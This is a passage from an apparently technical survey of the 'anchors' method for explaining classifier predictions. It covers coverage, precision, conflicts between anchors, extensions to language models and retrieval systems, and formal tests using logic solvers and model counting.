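Replacing words with "UNK" produces broken sentences, and a model may react to the damage itself. *LIME-LLM* (2026) addresses this problem in LIME by having a large language model write fluent altered texts. Its explanations scored 34% to 135% higher than standard LIME's on ROC-AUC, a measure of how well a ranking separates relevant items from irrelevant ones. The paper calls the construction of altered texts "a central bottleneck". The technique would need changes before it could be used for anchors, because it requests some texts that preserve the label and others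 close to the point where it flips. An anchor's precision is the share of altered inputs that keep the original label, so selecting them by their expected label would partly determine the precision in advance.

### What coin flips do to an anchor

Lopardo and colleagues analyzed mathematically how the "UNK" recipe affects anchors. The released code draws the number of copies of the text that will lose a given word, then picks those copies at random. The researchers proved that this is the same as flipping a fair coin for each word outside the rule in each copy and replacing the word if the coin lands heads.

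Coverage measured on D therefore depends only on the rule's length. A rule that names k word positions fits an altered text when all k coins land on tails, which has probability 2⁻ᵏ. The four-word anchor from the restaurant review in the first section would have a coverage of 1/16, or about 6%, whereas 12% of real reviews contain all four words. The released code searches for the shortest rule instead of the one with the largest coverage, because measuring coverage on real documents takes time and a suitable collection may not be available. On D, the shortest rule also has the largest coverage.

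The rest of Lopardo and colleagues' analysis covers models whose input is a list of a text's word counts, each multiplied by a weight that is larger for rarer words. This representation, TF-IDF, ignores word order. "UNK" is not in the model's vocabulary, so replacing a word with it has the same effect as deleting the word. They also replaced the search with an idealised version that examines every rule, keeps the shortest ones that reach the threshold, and picks the most precise of those.

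In the idealised version, a word that the model ignores can never appear in an anchor. Removing it from a rule leaves the precision unchanged and makes the rule shorter, so the shorter rule is selected. The released code doesn't guarantee this. Lopardo and colleagues ran it 100 times on a model in which the word "indie" had a coefficient of zero, and "indie" still appeared in four of the anchors. They suspect the approximate search is the cause. A word's appearance in a single anchor therefore doesn't prove that the model uses it, and running the search again is an easy check.

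### A word that vanishes when it is repeated

An anchor can also wrongly omit a word that the model needs. Suppose a model labels a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", the anchor correctly consists of both words.

Now suppose the review contains "very" m times and "good" once. Under the rule "good", the program keeps "good" and flips a separate coin for each "very". The label changes only if all m coins land on heads, which has probability 2⁻ᵐ. The rule's precision is therefore

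$$\mathrm{prec}(\{\text{good}\}) = 1 - 2^{-m}$$

| Times "very" occurs | Precision of the rule "good" | Anchor at τ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | very, good |
| 2 | 0.75 | very, good |
| 3 | 0.875 | very, good |
| 4 | 0.9375 | very, good |
| 5 | 0.969 | good |

At the fifth occurrence, "good" passes the threshold by itself, and "very" disappears from the anchor because the search selects shorter rules over longer ones. The model has not changed and still labels as negative every review without "very". Lopardo and colleagues saw the same switch between four and five occurrences when they ran the released code, with some variation between runs. With a threshold of τ = 0.90, the switch comes at the fourth occurrence, and with τ = 0.99, it comes at the seventh.

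If "very" and "good" each occurred six times, a rule with no conditions would have a precision of (1 − 2⁻⁶)², or 0.969. Software that allows empty anchors could then return one even though the model depends entirely on those two words.

This happens because D almost never removes every copy of a repeated word. For text, LIME removes all occurrences of a word together. If the anchor method did the same, the rule "good" would have a precision of 0.5 no matter how often "very" occurred, and "very" would stay in the anchor. Until the software changes, users explaining long or repetitive texts can delete all copies of a repeated word by hand and check whether the label changes.

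### Which words a longer anchor contains

Many text classifiers add up evidence from each word. A linear model labels a text positive when

$$\lambda_0 + \sum_j \lambda_j v_j m_j > 0$$

Here λ₀ is a constant, λⱼ is the model's coefficient for word j, vⱼ is the word's rarity weight, and mⱼ is how often it occurs. Lopardo and colleagues showed that, to a good approximation, the idealised search adds words in order of λⱼvⱼ, largest first, until the rule reaches the threshold. It leaves out words that push towards the negative label. The approximation is most reliable for texts with many different words and for rules that cover less than half of the text.

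This ranking does not depend on how often each word occurs. Suppose "superb" has a coefficient of 1 and a rarity weight of 7, while "good" has a coefficient of 2 and a rarity weight of 3. "Superb" ranks first because its coefficient times its rarity weight is 7, compared with 6 for "good". If "good" occurs three times and "superb" once, "good" contributes 18 to the score and "superb" contributes 7, but "superb" still enters the anchor first.

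They had no proof for neural networks, but they reasoned that a network is roughly linear for small changes around one text. They therefore replaced each coefficient with the network's partial derivative, which measures how fast its output changes with that word's value. They then compared the predicted words with the released code's anchors on three collections of reviews, using Jaccard similarity. This is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in at least one, so 1 is a perfect match.

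| Model and reviews | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic model, all positive predictions | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Logistic model, confidence below 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| 10-layer network, all positive predictions | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 10-layer network, confidence below 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

The match is good for uncertain predictions and poor for many confident ones. When the model is confident, the program has to remove a lot of words before the label changes, so many short rules pass, and the released code picks among them more or less at random. A similarity of 0.35 means about two-thirds of the words in the two sets didn't match, although Lopardo and colleagues say their results confirm the theory. An anchor for a confident prediction shows words that are enough to keep the label, but they may not be the most influential ones.

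They also repeated the neural network test with BERT choosing the replacement words, on a three-layer network and 50 restaurant reviews. The similarity was 0.83, so the same ranking still predicted the anchors well, but the anchors were longer and took ten times as long to compute. In this small test, changing D affected the anchor's length more than which words came first. The networks didn't use word order, so the result may not extend to models that do.

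### Anchors for large language models

A large language model can serve as an ordinary classifier if its instructions restrict it to a fixed set of labels, and the definition of an anchor then applies unchanged. Yu and colleagues used Llama and Gemma this way, and *LAMP* (2025), which explains language models through the reasons they give, ran the released anchors package on single words as a baseline. The "UNK" recipe has a different effect here, because a word-count model drops the token, while a language model reads it as part of the text and may respond to it.

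When the model writes free text, the condition, the altered input and "the same output" in the definition all need new meanings. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) defines a language model as a function that turns a prompt into a probability distribution over possible texts. Each answer is a sample from this distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Answers can also differ in wording but agree in content. Testing whether f(x) and f(z) are identical would therefore reject nearly every rule.

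Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems*, replace the comparison with a test that the user defines. The test, written O, returns 1 if an answer has the property of interest and 0 if it doesn't. It might look for an exact answer, or it might pass the text to a second language model that judges whether it contains misinformation. With such a test, the precision of an anchor becomes

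$$\mathrm{prec}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\cdot|A)}\big[P_{y \sim f(z)}(O(y)=1)\big]$$

where y is one answer to the altered prompt z. The formula averages over two kinds of variation, the changes to the prompt and the randomness of the answers. A precision of 0.95 could mean that 95% of the altered prompts always produce the property, or that every prompt produces it 95% of the time.

Randomness in a model's answers can also make it impossible to find an anchor. If a language model gives the target answer to the original prompt only 90% of the time, even a rule that fixes every word of the prompt has a precision of 0.90, which fails any higher threshold. Taking the majority of five answers would raise the precision to 0.991, but it takes five times as many queries, and the anchor then describes the model's usual answer instead of any single one.

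Rorseth and colleagues study systems that retrieve documents and add them to the prompt before the model answers. A condition is the presence of one document, and an altered input is the same prompt with some documents removed. Removing whole documents avoids broken sentences. In their example, a medical assistant retrieves three documents and recommends an ineffective treatment for long COVID. The rule "if document 2 is present, the answer is ineffective" has to hold for all four combinations that include document 2.

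Unlike anchors, these rules allow no exceptions among the combinations. The search starts with all the documents and removes them step by step. If a combination fails the test, every rule that names only documents from that combination fails too, so the search can skip those rules. Ten documents give 1,024 combinations, and finding all these rules took about 500 queries. With more than ten documents, the search can become impractical.

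Rorseth and colleagues then tested how well such rules hold up when a model's answers vary randomly. They used 50 questions from HotpotQA, where each question requires two facts, and supplied five documents per question, two of which were necessary. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 each answered up to ten times per combination of documents, and the majority answer was used. The rules' accuracy barely changed when the number of answers rose from one to ten. This is encouraging, but the answers were short facts, and a stable average over 50 questions can hide changes in individual rules.

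The search found nearly all the rules that Rorseth and colleagues expected, in which the two necessary documents together led to the correct answer. It also found many unexpected rules, in which the model needed only one of the documents or neither. The models sometimes guessed correctly despite instructions to use only the documents, probably because they had learned the facts in training. In other cases, a supposedly irrelevant document contained the missing fact. For example, when the question was whether the Beastie Boys or The Shins formed first, a document that dated an early Beastie Boys song worked as well as the one about the band. Rorseth and colleagues count the unexpected rules as errors, but many of them correctly describe what the model does.

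The output test also needs checking. An expert reviewed 100 verdicts from the language model that judged the answers. The expert found that it had recognised every correct answer, and that 98.9% of the answers it accepted were correct. This judge had the true answer to compare against. Detecting bias or bad medical advice is harder, and a judge's mistakes would be counted in the anchor's precision as if they were the model's behaviour.

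Conditions can be broader than words or documents. *Beyond Attribution* (2024) extends anchors, LIME and two other methods to concepts, so a condition might be "the review praises the acting". A large pre-trained model identifies the concepts and helps produce inputs with some of them changed. Such rules are easier to read, but their precision depends on how well the pre-trained model adds and removes a concept without changing the rest of the input.

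Rorseth and colleagues suggest relaxing their rules to allow some exceptions, which would turn them into anchors with documents as conditions. With five documents and every combination equally likely, this changes little for a deterministic model. A rule that names one document covers 16 combinations, so one exception lowers its precision to 0.9375, below the usual threshold. With six documents the rule covers 32 combinations, and one exception leaves its precision at 0.969, above the threshold. The relaxation matters more for a model whose answers vary randomly. If the model gives the target answer 99% of the time for each of the 16 combinations, a search that allows no exceptions and queries each combination once will reject the rule in about 15% of runs, even though the rule's precision of 0.99 qualifies it as an anchor.

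## How much of a model's behaviour anchors describe

An anchor applies only to inputs that meet all its conditions. In an experiment with simulated users, Ribeiro and colleagues measured how many inputs anchors apply to. A simulated user is a program that uses one explanation to predict the model's output for new inputs.

The experiment used three datasets, one each for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, and whether a Lending Club loan will turn out badly. For each dataset, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a logistic regression, an ensemble of 400 boosted decision trees and a neural network with two layers of 50 units. They computed an anchor and a LIME explanation for every instance in a validation set, then applied each explanation to a separate test set.

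Coverage in this experiment is the share of test rows for which the simulated user makes a prediction. Precision is the share of those predictions that match the model's output. An anchor user predicts whenever a row meets all of an anchor's conditions. LIME doesn't specify which rows its explanations cover, so the experiment included two kinds of LIME user. A naive user applies LIME's weights to every row. A tuned user predicts only when the weights give a probability above a cutoff. Ribeiro and colleagues set this cutoff separately for each model so that LIME's average precision equalled that of the anchors.

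| Data and model | Anchor precision | Naive LIME precision | Anchor coverage | Tuned LIME coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, logistic | 95.6% | 81.0% | 10.7% | 21.6% |
| Income, boosted trees | 96.2% | 81.0% | 9.7% | 20.2% |
| Income, neural network | 95.6% | 79.6% | 7.6% | 17.3% |
| Rearrest, logistic | 95.8% | 76.6% | 6.8% | 17.3% |
| Rearrest, boosted trees | 94.8% | 71.7% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
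| Rearrest, neural network | 93.4% | 65.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Loans, logistic | 99.7% | 80.2% | 28.6% | 12.2% |
| Loans, boosted trees | 99.3% | 79.9% | 28.4% | 9.1% |
| Loans, neural network | 96.7% | 77.0% | 16.6% | 5.4% |

The anchors' average precision was close to or above the 95% threshold for every model, although individual anchors can be much less precise. The naive LIME user made a prediction for every row and was wrong 19% to 34% of the time.

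The anchors' coverage was low. For the neural network that predicts rearrest, the average anchor applied to about 11 people in 1,000. On all three datasets, coverage was highest for logistic regression and lowest for the neural network. This is inconvenient because people mostly need explanations for the more complicated models. Coverage was higher for loans because a very low or very high credit score is enough to determine the prediction.

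At equal precision, LIME covered more than anchors for five of the nine models and less for the other four. But Ribeiro and colleagues chose LIME's cutoffs by looking at the test set, which is help a real user wouldn't have. The right cutoffs ranged from 67% to 91% and often differed greatly between models trained on the same data. A cutoff based on distance from the instance gave strictly worse results. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an anchor describes more of a model than a LIME explanation does. Ribeiro and colleagues went on to test separately whether an anchor's clearer boundary helps human users.

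### Why some anchors are so narrow

Coverage also varies between predictions of the same model. In the income data, one anchor for a low-income prediction is "no capital gain or loss, and never married". Another anchor is for a married blue-collar worker in his late twenties or thirties who finished high school. The model gives him a 0.57 probability of earning more than $50,000, which is so close to the decision boundary that, according to Ribeiro and colleagues, almost any change to his details would flip the prediction. His anchor has conditions on nine of his 12 features: country, capital loss, race, relationship, marital status, age, sex, education and occupation.

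An invented scoring model shows why this happens. It gives an applicant 10 points for owning a house and 1 point for each of ten minor features, and it approves anyone with at least 6 points. Altered applicants drawn from D have each of the 11 features independently with probability 1/2.

For a homeowner, "owns a house" is an anchor with a precision of 1 and a coverage of 50%. An applicant with no house and exactly six minor features has 6 points, so losing any one feature means rejection. A rule that fixes four of the six features has a precision of 94.5%, just below the precision threshold. Fixing five raises it to 98.4%, but the rule then covers only 1 in 32 altered applicants, or about 3%. Coverage is lower than for the homeowner because this applicant's prediction depends on many weak features instead of one strong one, and the anchor has to include most of them.

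A long anchor does not prove that the model was close to changing its prediction. In *Interpretable machine learning for finding intermediate-mass black holes*, Pasquato, Trevisan and colleagues (2023) trained boosted trees on simulated star clusters to predict which ones contain an intermediate-mass black hole. They applied the model to 161 real clusters in the Milky Way and published anchors for the 24 leading candidates. The anchors' coverage ranged from 0.6% to 7.4%, and at least six of them used all six of the model's features.

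The model gave the cluster NGC 6401 a probability of 0.54 and the cluster Pal 6 a probability of 0.9998, yet both anchors have six conditions and a coverage of 1.9%. Probability is only a rough guide to how far an input is from the boundary, but a user who saw only the two anchors could not have told which prediction was uncertain.

The coverage figures published by Pasquato and colleagues are all multiples of 1/161, so they probably come from counting real clusters. If so, each of the three anchors with 0.6% coverage applies only to the cluster it was meant to explain.

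### Choosing anchors that cover more together

Several anchors can describe more of a model than one, unless they all cover the same inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues choose them by adapting submodular pick, a procedure from their LIME paper. The original procedure chooses explanations that together contain the most important features, while the adapted one chooses a fixed number of anchors that together apply to as many validation instances as possible.

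The procedure is greedy. It starts with the anchor that applies to the most instances, and in each later round it adds the one that applies to the most instances not yet covered. Suppose anchor X covers 30% of instances, Y covers 28% and Z covers 12%. Y overlaps with X on 25% of all instances, and Z doesn't overlap with X. After X, the procedure picks Z because that brings the total to 42%, while Y would bring it to only 33%.

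"Submodular" means that an anchor never adds more new instances to a large collection than it would to a smaller part of that collection. This limits how far the greedy collection's coverage can fall below the best achievable with the same number of anchors. Suppose the best ten anchors cover a share M of the instances. At any point, adding all ten would raise coverage by at least the difference between M and the current coverage, so at least one of them would add a tenth of that difference or more. The greedy choice adds at least as much, so each round shrinks the difference by at least a tenth. After ten rounds, at most 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the original difference remains, so the greedy collection covers at least 65% of M.

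For the boosted trees that predict rearrest, ten anchors chosen this way covered roughly 50% of the test set, while a single anchor covered 4.8% on average. Ten LIME explanations chosen by submodular pick covered less than the ten anchors, even with LIME's tuned cutoff. If the ten anchors also covered about 50% of the validation set, no other ten from the same pool could have covered more than about 77% of that set.

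Ten anchors still leave half of the test set undescribed, and each further anchor adds less. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, generated anchors for the whole validation set of the same three datasets, using four types of model. The number of rules ranged from 50, for logistic regression on the loan data, to 597, for a neural network on the income data, which is probably too many for anyone to understand the model by reading them. For each model, the longest rule had between 12 and 17 conditions, counting the two ends of a numerical range separately.

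Submodular pick can also leave out an entire class. It counts instances regardless of label, so if a model approves 95% of loans, the first ten anchors may all be for approvals. *CFIRE* (2025), which presents another way of combining local explanations, identifies this as a weakness of the anchors method when the number of picks is too low. Its experiments therefore include a variant that keeps adding anchors until coverage stops rising. Another solution is to run submodular pick separately for each label.

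Another approach is to find one set of features that works across the whole model. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) compares the two approaches with a loan example. Income alone may be enough to explain one applicant's refusal, because the model would probably refuse anyone else with that income. But income may be a poor guide across all applicants, because the decision can also depend on debt. Income and debt-to-income ratio could divide the applicants into groups that the model treats consistently, such as those with high income and low debt. Using both features describes more of the model than a single anchor does, but gives some applicants a longer explanation than their case requires.

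### Conflicting anchors

Two anchors conflict if they have different predictions and the same input can meet the conditions of both. For example, the sentence "It was not good, but not bad either" meets the conditions of the conflicting film-review anchors "not, bad" and "not, good", so a user with both anchors cannot tell what the model will predict.

Ribeiro and colleagues thought such conflicts were unlikely, because anchors have high precision and submodular pick favours anchors with little overlap. For any conflict that did occur, they proposed alerting the user, suggesting further investigation and perhaps recommending a higher precision threshold.

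Siala and colleagues found conflicts among the anchors they generated for each of the 12 combinations of dataset and model. The table gives the share of conflicts among all pairs of anchors with different predictions.

| Model | Rearrest | Loans | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.31% | 2.47% | 4.03% |
| Random forest | 0.25% | 1.18% | 3.27% |
| Logistic regression | 7.81% | 9.38% | 7.86% |
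| Neural network | 0.52% | 1.07% | 3.61% |

These are shares of anchor pairs, so a conflict rate of 9.38% doesn't mean that 9.38% of loan applicants meet two contradictory anchors. For each pair, a logic solver checked whether any possible input could meet both sets of conditions, and counted a conflict if there was at least one. The solver's rules prevented a single feature from having two incompatible values, such as a length that is both 17 and over 30. The rules didn't cover links between features, so a pair could count as a conflict even if the only input that met both anchors was a female husband.

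On the loan data, logistic regression had eight times the conflict rate of the random forest, although the two models were almost equally accurate on the test set, at 83.5% and 83.6%. The difference is more likely to come from the breadth of the anchors than from the quality of the models. Logistic regression had the highest anchor coverage on every dataset in the 2018 experiment, and broad rules are more likely to overlap. Siala and colleagues observe that more accurate models tend to have fewer conflicts, and suggest that the quality of anchors depends on the quality of the model, but the loan data doesn't fit this well.

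### How many inputs a conflict can affect

The definition of precision limits how often a conflict can arise. Let A and B be two anchors with different predictions, both with a precision of at least τ under the same D. The model gives each input only one label, so an input that meets both rules must be an exception to at least one of them. The exceptions to A make up at most a share 1 − τ of the inputs it covers, which is (1 − τ)·cov(A) of all inputs. The same holds for B. Adding the two gives

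$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ both apply}) \ \le\ (1-\tau)\,\big(\mathrm{cov}(A)+\mathrm{cov}(B)\big)$$

If two conflicting anchors each cover 10% of inputs and τ is 0.95, they overlap on at most 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%, of inputs. At 4.8% coverage, the average for the boosted trees that predict rearrest, the limit is 0.48%. Conflicts can therefore be common among pairs of anchors and still affect few inputs.

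The same argument applies to a whole collection of anchors. Any input that meets two conflicting anchors is an exception to at least one of them, so the share of such inputs is at most (1 − τ) times the sum of all the coverages. With τ = 0.95, if ten anchors have coverages that add up to 60%, conflicts affect at most 3% of inputs. For 500 anchors that cover 10% each, the bound is 250%, so it doesn't limit the share at all. Ribeiro and colleagues' optimism is therefore reasonable for a short list chosen by submodular pick, but not for the full set of anchors from a validation set.

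Even a small overlap between conflicting anchors can include everything the narrower one covers. Suppose "credit score below 620" anchors a refusal and covers 20% of applicants, with a precision of exactly 0.95. Its exceptions are 1% of all applicants, and they could be exactly the applicants below 620 who have a guarantor. "Credit score below 620, with a guarantor" would then be an anchor for approval, and everyone it covers would also meet the anchor for refusal. At τ = 0.95, a narrow anchor can lie completely inside a conflicting one if the broad one covers at least 19 times as many inputs. Finding such a conflict is useful because the narrow anchor identifies a group for which the broad one fails.

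The bound requires both anchors to have the same D. For text and images, D consists of altered versions of one instance, so anchors from two different reviews don't share a D and the bound doesn't apply. For tables, the bound is only approximate, because the software overwrites columns to fit each rule. The bound also assumes that both anchors reach the threshold, which the search doesn't guarantee.

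Raising τ from 0.95 to 0.99 reduces the bound to a fifth for the same coverages, though the anchors will usually become narrower too. Siala and colleagues' search for conflicting pairs took at most 11 seconds per model, so software could run it before showing a user several anchors together.

### Rules from a surrogate decision tree

Conflicts disappear if the rules come from a single decision tree, because every input follows exactly one path from the root to a leaf. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) presents a tool that uses this property. For a black-box model, the tool trains a small tree, called a surrogate, to imitate the model's predictions. The conditions on an instance's path form the rule that explains it. The rule's precision is the estimated share of inputs at that leaf for which the black-box model's prediction matches the tree's.

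State and colleagues compared their tool with anchors on 100 people from the income data, with boosted trees as the black-box model. "Answered" in the table is the share of people for whom the method returned a rule.

| Method | Required precision | Answered | Conditions | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 0.80 | 100% | 1.6 | 0.887 | 0.234 |
| Anchors | 0.95 | 100% | 2.7 | 0.930 | 0.174 |
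| REASONX, tree depth 3 | 0.80 | 81% | 3.0 | 0.964 | 0.607 |
| REASONX, tree depth 3 | 0.95 | 70% | 3.0 | 0.979 | 0.694 |
| REASONX, tree depth 5 | 0.95 | 76% | 4.0 | 0.988 | 0.602 |

At a required precision of 0.95, REASONX returned rules with higher precision than anchors and three to four times the coverage. With a tree of depth 3, it was also more than 30 times as fast, not counting the time to train the tree. The anchors' average precision was 0.930, below the required 0.95, so some of the rules the anchors software returned were not anchors at that threshold.

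Part of REASONX's advantage comes from the cases it leaves out. It returns no rule if the tree's prediction differs from the model's or if the leaf's precision is too low. With a tree of depth 3 and a required precision of 0.95, this happened for 30 of the 100 people. The anchor search can keep adding conditions for a difficult instance, and the resulting narrow rules lower its averages. REASONX's coverage also rises with the required precision, because fewer people get a rule and those who do are mostly in large, easy groups. Even if cases without a rule count as zero coverage, REASONX averages 0.49, compared with 0.174 for anchors.

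The makeup of the data probably also raises the average coverage. About 76% of the people in the income dataset earn $50,000 or less, so one leaf of the tree can hold most of the population. Most of the sampled people then fall into that leaf, and its coverage largely determines the average. The 2018 experiment used balanced versions of its datasets, so its coverage figures are not directly comparable with these.

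For tabular data, a surrogate tree is probably the better way to describe as much of a model as possible with a few rules that never contradict each other. The depth-3 tree still differs from the model on about 8% of inputs, and State and colleagues have not extended the method to text or images. For a single difficult prediction, the anchor search is more likely to return a rule, though that rule may apply to almost no other inputs.

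## How often an anchor fails where it applies

A narrow anchor covers few inputs, and it can be wrong about some of them. The model may give an input a different label even when the input meets every condition of the anchor.

### Three sources of failure

Some failures are exceptions that the threshold τ allows. Others come from estimation error, when a rule whose true precision is below τ passes the search's test by chance.

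An anchor can also fail on inputs that the perturbation distribution D rarely or never produces. Suppose a bank's anchor for refusal is "credit score below 620 and a missed payment", and its validation data contain nobody under 21. For tabular data, D draws its values from the validation data, so every altered application has an age of 21 or over. The model might approve most 19-year-olds who fit the anchor, and sampling from D would never reveal this.

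Suppose D never produces a share s of the real inputs that fit an anchor, and the model gives another label to a share q of those. If the remaining real inputs resemble D, where the anchor's precision is p, its failure rate is

$$(1-s)(1-p) + s\,q$$

With p = 0.97, s = 0.2 and q = 0.5, the anchor fails for 12.4% of the real inputs it covers, but only 3% of those drawn from D.

Fresh samples from D can expose an estimation error, because the new estimate will probably fall below τ. Exposing the problem with the 19-year-olds requires inputs from a source other than D.

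### Testing an anchor with a logic solver

A stricter type of explanation allows no failures. An exceptionless explanation is a set of features S that fixes the prediction for every possible input:

$$\forall z:\ \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in S} z_i = x_i\Big) \rightarrow f(z) = f(x)$$

Researchers call S an abductive explanation if every input z that has the same values as the instance x for the features in S also gets the same label as x. This definition doesn't use D, τ or δ. Researchers usually also require S to be minimal, meaning that if any feature were removed, some input with a different label would match the remaining ones. Without this requirement, the full list of features would always qualify. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) calls an explanation "optimistic" if some input matches it but gets a different label.

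An anchor fails this standard if it has a counterexample, an input z with A(z) = 1 and f(z) ≠ f(x). A logic solver can search for one without trying every input. Given a list of constraints, it either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that none exist. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, applied this test to boosted trees. They translated each path through each tree into a constraint, then added the anchor's conditions and the requirement that the model predicts a class other than f(x). Any solution to these constraints is a counterexample, and a proof that there is none shows that the anchor holds for every input it applies to.

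One solver call answers the question for one anchor. The average time per anchor ranged from 0.05 to 1.33 seconds across datasets. But the solver needs access to the trees themselves, so the test doesn't work on a black-box model.

Conflicting anchors provide weaker evidence when the model can't be translated into constraints. A solver can use the rules alone to find an input that meets both anchors, and querying the model once on that input shows which of the two fails.

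### The pit viper and the toad

Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate the test with the Zoo dataset, which sorts animals into seven classes. Their example model has one tree per class, and each tree contains one yes-or-no question. The answer sets the score for that class, and the model predicts the class with the highest score.

| Question | Class | Score for pit viper | Score for toad |
|---|---|---|---|
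| Does it have a tail? | amphibian | −0.0547 | 0.0079 |
| Does it have feathers? | bird | −0.0547 | −0.0547 |
| Does it have six legs? | bug | −0.0552 | −0.0552 |
| Does it have fins? | fish | −0.0549 | −0.0549 |
| Does it have a backbone? | invertebrate | −0.0550 | −0.0550 |
| Does it give milk? | mammal | −0.0537 | −0.0537 |
| Is it venomous? | reptile | 0.0290 | −0.0445 |

The model labels the pit viper a reptile, and the anchor for this prediction is "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins". (Elsewhere the paper prints the third condition as "toothed", but no tree uses teeth, so this can't change the scores.) The toad in the dataset also meets all four conditions, but the model labels it an amphibian because its lack of a tail raises its amphibian score and its lack of venom lowers its reptile score.

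The toad is a real row in the dataset, so a D built from that data can produce it. The anchor's failure on it is therefore either an exception that τ permits or a result of estimation error. We can't tell which from one counterexample, because the answer depends on how often D produces such inputs.

Two of the anchor's conditions concern hair and teeth, which the model ignores. The anchor leaves out tail and venom, which separate reptiles from amphibians here. Ignatiev and colleagues' software repaired the rule to "no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail", which has no exceptions. With those six features fixed, every other class scores −0.0537 or less, while reptile scores at least −0.0445 whether or not the animal is venomous. Replacing "a tail" with "venomous" gives another rule with no exceptions, because reptile then scores 0.0290 and amphibian scores at most 0.0079.

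### Counterexamples on five datasets

Ignatiev and colleagues then trained boosted trees on five datasets, using 50 trees per class, each asking at most three questions in a row. Three of the datasets were the ones used in the 2018 anchors paper. The other two were COMPAS, which covers criminal defendants' risk of reoffending, and German, which labels people as good or bad credit risks. They computed an anchor for every distinct input and ran the solver on each anchor.

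| Dataset | Anchors tested | Share with a counterexample | Conditions per anchor | Conditions per exceptionless explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans (lending) | 4,414 | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Income (adult) | 5,579 | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| COMPAS | 778 | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Rearrest (recidivism) | 3,696 | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| German | 1,000 | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

The share of anchors with a counterexample rises with the difference between the last two columns. On the loan data, the model's predictions often depend on a single feature, so a short rule can hold without exceptions. On the German data, an explanation without exceptions needs nine conditions on average, so an anchor with two conditions is unlikely to be free of them.

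These shares don't show how often the anchors fail. The German data have 21 features, so an anchor with two conditions leaves 19 free. Even if each of those had only two possible values, the anchor would cover 2¹⁹, or 524,288, combinations. The solver rejects the anchor if there is a single exception, but a precision of 0.95 would allow about 26,000 if every combination were equally likely. On a complicated model, almost any rule that allows exceptions would fail this test.

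Ignatiev and colleagues applied the same test to LIME, treating its most important features as a rule. LIME's explanations had counterexamples less often than anchors did on four of the five datasets. On the income data, for example, 61.3% of LIME's explanations had one. But the comparison favours LIME, because LIME needs a target length and they gave it the length of an explanation with no exceptions. On the German data, LIME's rules therefore had about nine conditions, compared with two for the anchors, and 85.3% of LIME's rules still had a counterexample.

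### Counting the exceptions

Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, measured how many exceptions there are. They used binarized neural networks, whose weights and internal signals are all −1 or 1, because such a network translates exactly into a logical formula. A model counter, a program that estimates how many solutions a formula has, then gives the precision as

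$$\frac{\text{number of inputs that satisfy } A \text{ and get the label } f(x)}{\text{number of inputs that satisfy } A}$$

This fraction weights every combination of feature values equally. The anchors software was run on 300 randomly chosen inputs from each of three datasets, at a threshold of 0.95, and reported an average precision of about 0.99 on each dataset.

| Dataset | Average gap, all inputs | Counted precision implied by the gap | Average gap, inputs near the instance |
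|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 0.13 | about 0.86 | 0.08 |
| Income | 0.34 | about 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Rearrest | 0.25 | about 0.74 | 0.21 |

On the income data, the average anchor failed for roughly a third of the combinations it covered. The counts are approximate, and the counter is formally guaranteed only to come within a factor of 1.8 of the true number with a probability of at least 80%. But earlier tests had found typical errors of around 4%, far too small to explain a gap of 0.34.

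The last column covers only inputs that satisfy the anchor and differ from the instance in at most half of the remaining features. Anchors did better on these inputs, as Narodytska and colleagues expected, but the gap hardly changed on the rearrest data. Many of these "near" inputs still differ from the instance in several features. If an anchor leaves ten yes-or-no features free, 638 combinations change at most five of them, and 462 of those (72%) change four or five. The test is therefore weak evidence about inputs that differ from the instance in only one or two features.

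The count over all inputs doesn't strictly need a logical formula, because random sampling would estimate the same fraction efficiently, as Narodytska and colleagues note. Anyone who can query a black-box model can therefore run this check by keeping the anchor's features fixed and choosing a random value for each of the others.

### The dispute over which inputs count

A defender of anchors can reply that both 2019 studies test a claim Ribeiro and colleagues never made. They define precision as an average over D, and for tables, most of each altered input in D comes from a real row. The solver and the model counter include every combination of values, even a husband who is female and has never been married. No such person appeared in the training data, so the model's label for one is close to arbitrary and affects nobody.

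For example, the pit viper's anchor in the zoo model leaves five yes-or-no questions open (tail, feathers, six legs, backbone and venom), which gives 32 combinations. The model labels only three of them reptiles, so the anchor's counted precision would be 9%. But half of the combinations have feathers, half have six legs, and the count gives a feathered, six-legged animal without a backbone the same weight as a snake.

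The results on real data support the defender. In Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment with simulated users, anchors for boosted trees matched the model's label on about 95% of the held-out rows they covered in both the income and the rearrest data. The solver found counterexamples to most anchors for similar models on the same two datasets. Both results can hold because an anchor can match the model's label for 19 of 20 real people and still have thousands of exceptions among combinations of feature values that few or no real people have.

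*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) defends the strict test. The 2018 paper describes an anchor as a rule under which changes to the other feature values "do not matter". Marques-Silva argues that if this is true, an anchor should hold without exception, and most do not. He accepts the criticism that some inputs may be impossible, but still concludes that such explanations are unlikely to make AI more trustworthy. He supports this with the counting study's finding that the wrong prediction is fairly likely even when the anchor applies.

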